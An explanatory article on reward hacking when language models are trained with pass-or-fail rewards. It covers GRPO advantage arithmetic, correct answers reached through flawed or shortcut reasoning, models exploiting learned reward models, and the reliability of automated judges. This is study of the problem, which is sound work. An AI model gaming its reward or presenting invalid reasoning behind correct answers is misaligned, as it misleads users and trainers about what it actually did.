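# Reward hacking when language models are trained on outcome-only rewards

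## Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a large language model using an automatic check that scores each response. The check looks at the final output, such as a number that should match an answer key, a multiple-choice letter, or a program that should pass a set of tests. The reward is 1 if the output passes and 0 if it fails, and the training algorithm makes responses like those that passed more likely. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the term to a training recipe called Tülu 3. They credit the Chinese company DeepSeek with popularizing the approach through its model DeepSeek-R1, and report that most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR.

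An outcome reward depends only on the final output, while a process reward also scores the reasoning steps that lead to it. Outcome rewards take less work to assign because nobody has to read the reasoning. For the same reason, a careful derivation, a lucky guess, a memorised answer and a shortcut (a repeatable way of earning the reward without doing the intended reasoning) all receive the same reward if they end in the same output. How much harm this does is contested, and much of the argument depends on how a single training step works.

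### One training step

A training step starts with a prompt, such as a competition problem whose answer is a whole number. The model, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy, writes several responses, called rollouts. The rollouts differ because the model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from its predicted probabilities. A verifier, the program or model that checks outputs, extracts the final answer from each rollout, compares it with the reference answer and assigns the reward. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly, and the next step uses the updated model.

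*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Each of the 10,400 training steps covered 32 questions, with 16 rollouts per question. A rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later twice that. DeepSeek's pool of reasoning problems included 26,000 mathematics questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, and sets of programming and logic problems. The team left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. It added a second reward for putting the reasoning between designated tags, regardless of what the reasoning said.

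How strongly each rollout affects the weights depends on the algorithm. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which its researchers had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO scores each rollout against the other rollouts for the same prompt. The score is called the advantage:

advantage = (the rollout's reward − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

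If four of the eight rollouts in a group are correct, the rewards are four 1s and four 0s, so the mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. A correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and an incorrect one gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A correct rollout is reinforced much more strongly when success is rare. If only one of the eight is correct, the mean falls to 0.125 and the standard deviation to about 0.33, which gives the correct rollout an advantage of about +2.65 and each incorrect one about −0.38.

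For each token in a rollout, the algorithm divides the token's probability under the new weights by its probability under the weights that generated the rollout, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. It looks for weights that maximize the total. To keep the model from changing too much, the algorithm clips the ratio, so that pushing a probability beyond a set range brings no further gain, and applies a penalty (the KL divergence) that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy. With an outcome reward, every token in the rollout has the same advantage, even in a response of 5,000 tokens. The update therefore raises or lowers the probabilities of a key insight and an arithmetic slip together if they appear in the same response.

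An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), takes its baseline from a second network, the value model, which predicts the eventual reward from a partial response. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that this is nearly impossible for long reasoning, since the language model may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on. GRPO uses the group average instead, which cuts the copies of model weights in memory from three to two, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In DeepSeek's own comparison on a mathematics benchmark, carefully tuned PPO did almost as well as GRPO, so the main reason to prefer GRPO is that it needs fewer computing resources.

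### Groups without a learning signal

If all eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 1, each reward minus the mean is 0, and no rollout has any advantage. The same happens when all eight are wrong. The standard deviation is also zero in both cases, which would make the formula 0/0, but the version that Gupta and Joshi give has a tiny constant in the denominator, so the result is zero. The model has generated eight long responses and learned nothing from the verifier. Only the KL penalty, which doesn't depend on the reward, still has an effect.

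If the model solves a problem with probability p, and the rollouts are independent, a group of eight is unanimous (all passes or all failures) with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is less than 1% at p = 0.5, but 66% at p = 0.95 or p = 0.05. So nearly all of the learning comes from problems that the model solves only some of the time. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum for Reasoning*, call the unanimous case "zero-advantage collapse" and point out that it becomes more common during training, because the model learns to solve the easy prompts every time but still never solves the hard ones.

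DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, filters out groups in which every answer gets the same reward, so they take up no room in the batch. Dr. GRPO, another variant, drops the division by the standard deviation, which changes the relative weight of easy and hard prompts but still gives these groups zero advantage. Neither variant corrects nonsensical derivations in a group whose eight answers are all right, because the verifier passes all eight.

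### Scoring the answer or scoring the steps

GRPO can also use a process reward. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version, a reward model (a network trained to grade responses) scores every step, the algorithm normalises the scores across the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. *DeepSeekMath* reports that this did better than the outcome version on a small model (1.3 billion parameters). Both versions used a learned reward model, so the experiment did not compare a process reward with simply checking answers against the answer key.

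Before GRPO was introduced, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback at DeepMind, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In the outcome-based arm, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem, the researchers fine-tuned it on those with the correct final answer, and then they repeated the cycle. In the process-based arm, the model learned to imitate full solutions written by humans. Final-answer error was nearly the same, at 23.5% for the outcome arm and 22.3% for the process arm. But among solutions with the correct final answer, human annotators found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of those from the outcome arm and 11.4% of those from the process arm.

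In one of their examples, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model must work out how many masks he uses every two days. It multiplied 3 by 2, then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", and reached the correct answer, 12.

The gap in reasoning errors is suggestive but imprecise. The outcome arm's error rate is 7.9% if an error counts only when both annotators saw it, and 31.7% if it counts when either did. The process arm's rates are 4.8% and 18.0%, so the two ranges overlap considerably. The process arm was also trained by supervised imitation, without a process reward.

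Another result from the same experiments favours outcome feedback. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only on whether final answers were correct, yet its predictions agreed with human judgements of individual steps (85%) more often than with its training labels (77%). When they used this model as the reward in place of the answer key, reasoning errors fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They argue that this happens because a network can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer internally. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer.

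The next year, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI argued more firmly for process supervision in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of model-written solutions to MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and used them to train a process reward model. This model then picked the best of many candidate solutions to each problem. Its picks were correct on 78.2% of a 500-problem test set, well above the result for a reward model trained only on final answers. On 234 fresh exam questions, the process reward model scored 72.9% and the model trained on final answers scored 63.8%.

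Those two reward models had learned from different data, so the group also ran a smaller, controlled experiment that varied only the type of label. Step labels again gave better results. Outcome labels from a strong process model also beat outcome labels from the answer key, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning and that the key marks as correct. They explain the difference between their findings and DeepMind's by the amount of supervision. In their account, a little process feedback does about as well as a lot of outcome feedback, and the difference between the two methods grows with scale. But they never used reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their evidence concerns choosing among finished solutions, and a reward model that chooses well may still fail once another model trains against it.

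According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the team avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored outcomes or steps, because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training, and because retraining them takes computation and complicates the pipeline. The first version of the report, quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), raises three problems with process rewards: a step is hard to define in general reasoning, its correctness is hard to judge, and using a model to judge it "inevitably leads to reward hacking". The researchers also suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit the model. With rule-based rewards alone, DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. This is strong evidence that outcome rewards can raise final-answer accuracy, but it doesn't show how many of the new correct answers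 came with valid reasoning, because the AIME score counts only the answers.

Step labels no longer require large teams of annotators. Math-Shepherd, a method described in *LeanPRM* (2026), rates a step by sampling continuations from it and checking how many reach the correct answer. *LeanPRM* itself uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. More recent experiments still support the objection about exploitation. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a model trained against a conventional process reward model learned to give empty or nonsensical responses, which scored highly. With a newer kind of process reward model, training took longer to fail, but the model eventually ended its responses after a single step. Confidence in rule-based checks has also weakened, since Gupta and Joshi document many errors in verifiers that earlier work had treated as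 exact.

### What counts as reward hacking

People often use "reward hacking" for any behaviour that earns reward in an unwelcome way. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the term a formal criterion. It compares the training reward with the true reward, which is the score an ideal verifier would give. The pair is hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the training reward but lower on the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point of true reward, but the training reward counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns a training reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms earns a training reward of 0 and a true reward of 2.

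Both inequalities are strict. Li, Woo and colleagues restate the criterion for language models in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) and stress that two policies with equal training reward but different true reward do not by themselves amount to hacking. The criterion is very easy to meet. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every randomised policy is allowed, a pair of rewards fails to meet it only when one of them is constant or the two rank all policies identically. Hackability therefore means that a reversal is possible, and experiments must determine whether a given training run produces one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies the term to actual runs, defining hacking as optimising the training reward in a way that leaves a policy with less true reward than a chosen base policy, such as the model before training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025)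 describes this definition as the less strict of the two. Under it, a model may lose true reward late in training and still not count as hacking, as long as its true reward stays above the base policy's.

Every version requires someone to specify the true reward. For reasoning tasks, the two obvious candidates are a correct final answer and a correct final answer with a valid derivation. Under the second, the verifier wrongly rewards every rollout that has a correct answer but an invalid step. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls these rollouts flawed positives.

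A hypothetical model answers 70 of 100 problems correctly, 65 of them by valid reasoning. After more training it answers 80 correctly, but only 50 by valid reasoning, so its training reward rises from 0.70 to 0.80. If the goal was valid derivations, this is a clear case of reward hacking, because the true reward has dropped from 0.65 to 0.50. If the goal was only correct answers and the verifier makes no mistakes, the true reward has risen along with the training reward, and no hacking has occurred. If the model had instead answered 70 correctly after the extra training, 50 of them by valid reasoning, its training reward would have stayed at 0.70, and the strict criterion would not apply even though the reasoning had become worse.

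Uesato and colleagues also applied outcome-based training to the model that had already learned from human solutions. Final-answer error fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while reasoning errors among the correct answers rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The share of all problems with both a correct answer and sound steps rose from about 69% (77.7% × 88.6%) to about 70% (79.8% × 87.9%). On these point estimates, the run was not reward hacking under either intention, although the error rates alone could suggest that the model had traded sound reasoning for right answers.

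## Correct answers reached through flawed reasoning

A flawed positive is a response with a correct final answer but at least one invalid step in its written reasoning. A step is invalid if it is false or doesn't follow from the problem and the steps before it. The definition covers only the text, so readers can apply it without knowing what happened inside the model. Readers disagree about how much justification a step needs, which is partly why published rates of flawed positives differ.

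In an accepted error, by contrast, the answer is wrong and the verifier rewards it anyway, for example because the answer key contains the same mistake. Faulty keys are common for hard questions. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of very difficult questions, and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or physically defective. On three other sets of physics problems, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) attributes 148 of 152 audited cases to errors in the benchmark or its grader and four to the model.

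A written explanation can also misstate how the model got its answer. A model might recall an answer from its training data and then write a derivation that played no part in producing it. If every step is valid, this is not a flawed positive. It might instead write a faulty derivation that had no influence on the answer. Counts of flawed positives therefore measure the quality of the written argument and give only indirect evidence about the computation that produced the answer. Tampering with tests, such as editing a test file so that a broken program passes, is a separate problem because it corrupts the check itself.

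### Six types

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted flawed positives by type of fault. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with four billion parameters, on about 9,000 mathematics problems using PPO and an outcome reward. The trained model then wrote 680 solutions, four for each of 170 questions from four mathematics benchmarks. An automated pass proposed recurring kinds of fault, and four annotators reviewed the results. They discarded five questions, four of them because the mathematics was beyond the annotators or left them unsure. The counts below add up to 131, and the examples are simplified from the paper.

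| Type | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | 34 | The model divides by x without checking that x isn't zero. The solution is x = 2, so no harm results. |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | It cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4. |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | 21 | It finds that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that this holds for every n. |
| Miracle steps | 21 | After some confused working, it suddenly writes the correct x = 1003 with no justification. |
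| Unverified assumptions | 18 | It assumes that a triangle is equilateral. The triangle with the largest area, which the problem asks about, happens to be equilateral. |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | It computes x = −5 instead of x = 5, but the question asks for the absolute value. |

Coincidences also occur in longer arguments. In one problem, a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up two units and reflects it in the y-axis. After six applications the point is at (−7, −1), and the model must find where it started. Undoing one application requires reversing all three operations, but the model counted each reversed operation as a whole application. It therefore reversed only six operations, which undid the process twice, and gave the result as the starting point. The answer was correct because applying the process twice returns any point to its original position, but the model did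 not use this fact.

A single response can contain several types of reasoning error. In one problem, the model had to find all pairs of functions f and g that satisfy an equation. It tried two pairs that failed, then wrote down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it. It checked n = 1 and declared the pair valid for every n. In a final attempt to show that no other pair works, it computed f(f(n)) as n² instead of n, but this error didn't affect the answer.

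### Are miracle steps memorised answers?

Mang and colleagues suspected that in a miracle step, the model jumps to an answer it already had because its derivation failed. To test this, they made the model give only a final answer and used beam search (a procedure that keeps the most probable continuations) to list 64 candidates. The list included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types of flawed positive.

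These rates are far above chance. Answers in AIME, the American competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the correct one 6.4% of the time. Mang and colleagues also argue that the rates can't be explained by easy problems, since the model solved fewer than 20% of the competition-level ones in a single attempt even with written reasoning. The correct answer turned up about as often on OlympiadBench, where answers include formulas and functions and are harder to guess. The researchers conclude that memorisation from pretraining probably contributes.

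The probe shows that the model can often reach the answer without writing any reasoning. It is weaker evidence that the model remembers the answer, because the model could also estimate or partly calculate it internally. For one AIME problem with the answer 809, the list also contained 807, 808 and 810, which is consistent with either an estimate or a memory. The sample is also small. If the probe covered the 21 miracle steps in the table, a 20-point gap is about four cases. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the link to memorisation remains indirect without full information about the training data. Repeating the probe on problems written after the training data was collected would be a better test.

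### Rates in the models of 2025

*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest overall rate of flawed reasoning among correct answers. It tested two open models trained with outcome rewards, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 146 olympiad-style problems with definite answers. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning, and different experts reviewed each annotation in three rounds. The models answered 117 of the 146 problems correctly (80.1%) but gave sound reasoning for only 58 (39.7%), so 59 of the 117 correct answers (50.4%) were flawed positives. The share was 46% for the preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad, 42% for problems from an online olympiad forum, and 100% for the International Mathematical Olympiad (all 13 correct answers).

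Some of these failures are blatant. In a geometry problem, the model reduced the requested quantity to 5(x − 3)/(x − 5), where x is a side length greater than 5, and then wrote that this "simplifies to 3". The correct answer was 3, but the expression equals 3 only if x = 0, which is impossible here. In another problem, the model had to find a value of a function from two inequalities. It assumed without justification that the function was quadratic, and got the right value.

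Mang and colleagues tested four leading models on a deliberately difficult set of 32 questions, which their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts but never with sound reasoning. Each model gave one response per question, and human annotators checked the responses. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5-thinking, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. On one geometry question, all four models overlooked the different orders in which four points could lie on a line. The annotators found o4-mini's solutions so terse that they were hard to assess, which may have raised its rate. Because of how the questions were chosen, these rates (14% to 48%) are weak evidence of how often the same models reason incorrectly on ordinary problems.

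*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic accuracy, which checks only the answer, with manual accuracy, which also checks the solution. The gap between the two persisted no matter how many solutions the models generated per problem.

Correct answers with flawed reasoning also occur outside mathematics. *SEABED* (2026), a benchmark of questions about Southeast Asian audio, reports the share of correct answers whose stated reasoning had no basis in the recording or contradicted it. This was 8.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 15.0% for GPT-Audio 1.5 and 26.1% for MERaLiON-3-10B. Another language model assigned these labels, with only a small human spot check. In *GRACE* (2026), which tests reasoning from a supplied text, 49.5% of the responses with at least one step unfaithful to the text still reached the correct answer. The share of correct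 responses that contained such a step can't be calculated from this figure alone.

All of these studies examined finished models, so they cannot show whether outcome rewards made flawed positives more common. That requires measurements during training (see "Effects on accuracy in ordinary training runs").

### Harmless slips and missing proofs

Guo and colleagues require every step to follow from the ones before it, so a solution can fail because of a mistake that doesn't matter. One of their problems involves four passwords, A to D. A is used in week 1, and each later week's password is chosen at random from the three not used the week before. The task is to find the probability that A is used in week 7. The model found the correct recurrence, P(n+1) = (1 − P(n))/3, and used it to reach the correct answer, 61/243. It then tried to confirm this with a general formula and made two sign errors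 that cancelled out. Guo and colleagues describe the whole solution as "doubly-flawed", but without the unnecessary check it would be a complete and valid derivation.

The clearest evidence of how much this matters comes from the 2026 physics study, in which Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions to 79 HLE questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and corrected faulty reference answers. Physicists annotated most of the solutions, two language models debated all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (15.6%) contained a false step. In eight of these, the model fixed the error or abandoned the line of reasoning that contained it. Another seven had errors in side remarks, and seven had calculation errors that did not change the requested result.

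Only two of the 154 (1.3%) had a real flaw in the argument for the answer. One question asked whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute to the bridge. The model answered "down" because the *amplitude* decreases, but the frequency falls because of the added mass. The other question required counting the eigenvalues below 14 in a physical theory, and the model wrongly argued that they come in identical pairs. Two of them are distinct, at about 11.79 and 11.85, but the count was still right because both are below 14.

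Yeadon and colleagues may have missed some errors, since they knew the reference answers when they set the labels, and 16 of the 24 labels rested on the lead author's judgement. Their rule for missing arguments is also lenient. They count a plausible but unproven claim as an error only if it is false, whereas Guo and colleagues count unjustified conclusions as flaws. This difference matters a lot for problems like this one from the Chinese contest. The polynomial x⁵ − 10x³ + ax² + bx + c has five real roots, and the task is to find the greatest possible value of the largest root, m. The model assumed that the other four roots are equal, which gives m = 4. The assumption is true at the maximum, but the model never proved that no other arrangement gives a larger m. A short proof starts from the fact that the five roots sum to 0 and their squares sum to 20, so the other four sum to −m and their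 squares sum to 20 − m². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, m² ≤ 4(20 − m²), which gives m ≤ 4.

If the true reward requires only a correct answer, a harmless slip or a true but unproved assumption isn't reward hacking. If it requires a complete proof, solutions with either fault receive a training reward that they shouldn't. Even then, a model that makes careless side remarks at a constant rate throughout training doesn't meet the strict criterion. A rate of flawed positives is more informative if it separates errors that the answer depends on from other errors. By that standard, the errors in the two physics solutions and the geometry "simplification" are serious, the password solution is fine, and the polynomial solution omits the hardest part of the problem.

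### Shortcuts without a false step

A model can also skip the intended reasoning without writing anything false. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) define solution hacking as reaching the correct answer by using a shortcut, such as guessing, searching or recalling a formula, at an essential step in place of the ability the problem should test. They ask whether the shortcut replaces the central step, whether it bypasses the intended ability rather than being another legitimate way to use it, and whether the reasoning establishes the answer or only shows that a candidate fits some of the conditions.

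In one chemistry example, a model was asked to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that it fits, but it never calculated the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), so it had not ruled out the alternatives. Every statement it made could be true, so a search for invalid steps might miss this gap.

Ren and colleagues' example from mathematics is less convincing. The problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of six consecutive primes until one product matched. The match proves the answer, because a whole number has only one prime factorisation. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model did not derive the answer using number theory, but whether it is one depends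 entirely on what the problem setter wanted to test.

To measure how common such solutions are, Ren and colleagues had experts with PhDs label 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, without showing them an automatic verdict. Each solution was labelled by a single expert, who later reviewed the label. They used the labels to refine the instructions for a panel of three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which decides by majority vote. If one of the three produced the solution, it does not vote, and the other two must agree before the solution counts as a hack. The judges see the problem and the solution but not the reference answer.

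The panel then examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to contest problems and HLE questions. It flagged 8.2% of correct answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 11.0% from Kimi K3, 21.0% from GPT-5.5, 23.7% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 44.1% from GPT-4.1, an older model that the researchers included as a weak reference. Counting right and wrong answers together, the share of solutions flagged rose with difficulty, from 2.2% on textbook-level problems to 28.3% at contest level and 37.4% on HLE.

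When the models reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, they mostly could not derive the results properly. The researchers told three of the models to commit to a derivation in advance and to decline if they could not complete it. The models declined 22.5% of the problems, and accuracy on hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and free of hacks fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%.

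Ren and colleagues conjecture that RLVR may explain the behaviour, since guessing and checking earns more reward than giving up, but they ran no training experiment to test this. Their comparison of successive model versions also shows no consistent trend. The rate fell from 49.5% in GPT-5.1 to 37.0% in GPT-5.4. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in 4.8.

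### How reliable are automatic judges?

Expert annotation is slow, so large studies rely on language models to find flawed solutions. Mang and colleagues checked Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments against those of human annotators on 859 solutions with correct answers. Some of the solutions came from their outcome-trained model and the rest from a second model, trained with a reward built on the six types (see "Rewards that also judge the reasoning").

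| | Gemini: sound | Gemini: flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: sound | 462 | 93 |
| Humans: flawed | 9 | 295 |

The paper reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.90 for identifying sound solutions. For identifying flawed ones, the F1 score is 0.85. Gemini caught 295 of the 304 solutions that humans considered flawed (97%), but 93 of its 388 flags (24%) were false alarms, so the paper's statement that it wrongly flags very few solutions is too generous. Gemini classified 45% of these correct answers as flawed positives, compared with 35% for the human labelers.

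False alarms matter most where flawed positives are rare. On OlympiadBench, the annotators agreed with 118 of Gemini's 136 flags. On the easier MATH500, they considered 50 of the 94 solutions it flagged to be sound. A high rate of flawed positives on easy problems is therefore weak evidence if only a model measured it.

Weaker judges detect flawed solutions much less reliably. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, F1 scores for detecting flawed solutions ranged from 0.53 for QwQ-32B, one of the two models that wrote the solutions, to 0.83 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. QwQ-32B's score rose to 0.74 when it checked each step separately against a list of common errors.

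Ren and colleagues' panel wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions that experts considered clean and missed 39% of the hacks. They describe their rates as lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms, 40 to 32. But they had deliberately filled the labelled sample with suspected hacks, and at the same error rates, false alarms would outnumber misses in any set where fewer than about 30% of solutions are hacks. They did correct for the sampling with an earlier single judge, and this still raised the estimates for the three strongest models, from 31% to about 37% in mathematics and from 21% to about 38% in chemistry. However, that correction covers right and wrong answers together, so it doesn't establish that a figure such as 8.2% of correct answers is too low.

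In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026), a human inspector confirmed that all 180 responses a GPT judge had flagged contained a wrong step. This result should be interpreted with care because the responses were not limited to correct answers, and the inspector started from the step the judge had pointed out.

Giving a judge the answer key doesn't help it catch flawed positives. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight models as judges. Without the key, the models caught about half of the 24 flawed positives on average. With it, they caught 30 percentage points more of the solutions with *wrong* answers but 8 points fewer of the flawed positives, though that drop could be chance (95% interval: −20 to +3 points). *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes how a judge can overlook flawed reasoning when the answer is correct. Given a correct solution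 with its steps in scrambled order, GPT-5.4 solved the problem itself, confirmed the answer and dismissed the disorder as "not ideal".

Yeadon and colleagues then changed the answer key but not the solutions. When the key gave the same wrong answer as a solution, seven judges flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than with the true key, and 39 points less often than with no key. When they paired sound solutions with a wrong key, flags rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the new cases the judge claimed to find an error in an intermediate step. A faulty answer key can therefore cause errors in judging the reasoning as well as in simply checking the answer, and if the model has made the same mistake as the key, both methods are likely to pass its solution.

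## How group-relative training rewards flawed reasoning

When the reward is 1 or 0, a rollout's advantage in GRPO depends only on whether the verifier accepted it and how many rollouts in its group were accepted. If the verifier accepts k of G rollouts, each accepted rollout has an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each rejected one has −√(k/(G − k)). Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, stress that the rollout's content doesn't enter this formula, so a correct guess and a correct derivation in the same group have the same weight in the update.

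For a group of eight, the formula gives these values:

| Rollouts accepted | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none rejected |

### Four groups worked by hand

Suppose that one rollout reaches the correct answer and seven fail. The successful rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, so the update makes its reasoning more likely. The increase is the same whether the model solved a hard problem with a sound derivation or got 1/4 from 16/64 by cancelling the 6s.

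Lone successes are most common on hard problems, where a larger share of correct answers are also lucky. Wang and colleagues write the success rate as r + (1 − r)g, where r is the chance of reaching the answer by reasoning and g is the chance of reaching it in any other way. In the MATH training set, 24% of the problems have a whole-number answer from −10 to 10, and a random guess in that range is right 4.76% of the time. If a model derives such an answer in 2% of its attempts and guesses otherwise, about 70% of its correct answers are guesses, compared with under 5% if it derives the answer half the time.

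Wang and colleagues overstate how accurate guessing is on this dataset. They report that picking at random from the ten most common answers scores 20.6%. The most common answer, 2, is right for only 2.69% of the problems, so a single random pick from the ten cannot average more than that. The 20.6% is probably the share of problems whose answer is one of the ten.

In the second group, one rollout is again sound and seven fail, but the verifier wrongly accepts three of the failures. With four rollouts accepted, the sound rollout's advantage drops from +2.65 to +1. The advantage of the three accepted failures rises from −0.38 to +1, and that of the other four falls from −0.38 to −1. Three quarters of the positive weight now goes to wrong answers. The numbers would be the same if the three extra accepted rollouts were flawed positives, which reach correct final answers through flawed reasoning.

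If the trainer discovers the mistake afterwards and sets the advantages of the three accepted errors to zero, this only partly repairs the update. The sound rollout's advantage stays at +1 because the group mean and standard deviation still include the false rewards. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies this problem and proposes reducing the influence of suspect rewards before computing the group's statistics (see "Rewards that also judge the reasoning").

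A distorted baseline can also turn the update against correct answers. In an example from *TRUER* (2026), the trainer has no answer key and rewards whichever answer is most common. Of 32 rollouts, 18 share the same wrong answer, 10 are correct and 4 give other wrong answers. The formula gives the 18 wrong rollouts +0.88 and the 10 correct ones −1.13. With a proper answer key, the correct rollouts would get +1.48 and all the others −0.67. *TRUER* adds that rejecting the false majority is not enough, because if the trainer doesn't also accept the correct answer, every reward may be 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

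In the last group, all eight rollouts reach the correct answer by flawed reasoning, so every advantage is zero and training does not correct the reasoning. Groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect are common, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026). Using the rates at which Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, solved the 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups would be like this with eight rollouts per problem, and 17% with 64.

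Responses with the same outcome can still differ in how much the answer depends on the reasoning. Chen and colleagues measured this by comparing the probability the model assigns to its answer with and without the preceding reasoning. The gap varied within over 95% of the groups whose rollouts all had the same outcome. However, a large gap doesn't show that the reasoning is valid, because a model can depend heavily on an invalid argument.

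### Why sound reasoning can still gain on average

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that GRPO favours sound reasoning even though it rewards only answers. For a given prompt, let p be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning. Sound reasoning reaches the correct answer with probability α (alpha), and flawed reasoning does so with probability β (beta). Their theorem has two premises:

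- Sound reasoning succeeds more often than flawed reasoning, so α > β. They call this "logical coherence".
- The group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be close to their expected values, and the rewards are not all the same.

The theorem then states that sound reasoning has a positive expected advantage and flawed reasoning has a negative one. It assumes a simplified update without clipping or a KL penalty, and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

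The proof takes a few lines. The expected reward across the group is

μ = pα + (1 − p)β

A sound rollout earns α on average, and a flawed one earns β. Subtracting the mean gives

α − μ = (1 − p)(α − β)

β − μ = −p(α − β)

Dividing both expressions by the standard deviation, which is σ = √(μ(1 − μ)) for a reward of 1 or 0, gives the expected advantages. Since σ is positive, the first is positive and the second is negative when α > β, and both signs flip when α < β.

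The following cases all start with 30% sound rollouts:

| α | β | Mean reward | Sound share of correct answers | Advantage, sound | Advantage, flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 79% | +1.18 | −0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 44% | +0.58 | −0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.845 | 21% | −0.68 | +0.29 |

In the middle case, more than half of the correct answers come from flawed reasoning, yet the update still favours sound reasoning because flawed rollouts fail more often and each failure counts against them. A high rate of flawed positives, such as the 50% that Guo and colleagues found on olympiad problems, therefore isn't enough to determine whether training is making reasoning better or worse. That also depends on how often flawed reasoning fails.

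Wen and colleagues expect α to rise and β to fall during training, which would widen the gap and speed up the improvement. The theorem doesn't prove that α and β will change this way, because it assumes both are fixed. They try to measure the change directly in their experiments (see "Whether the reasoning improves along with the answers").

### Does sound reasoning succeed more often?

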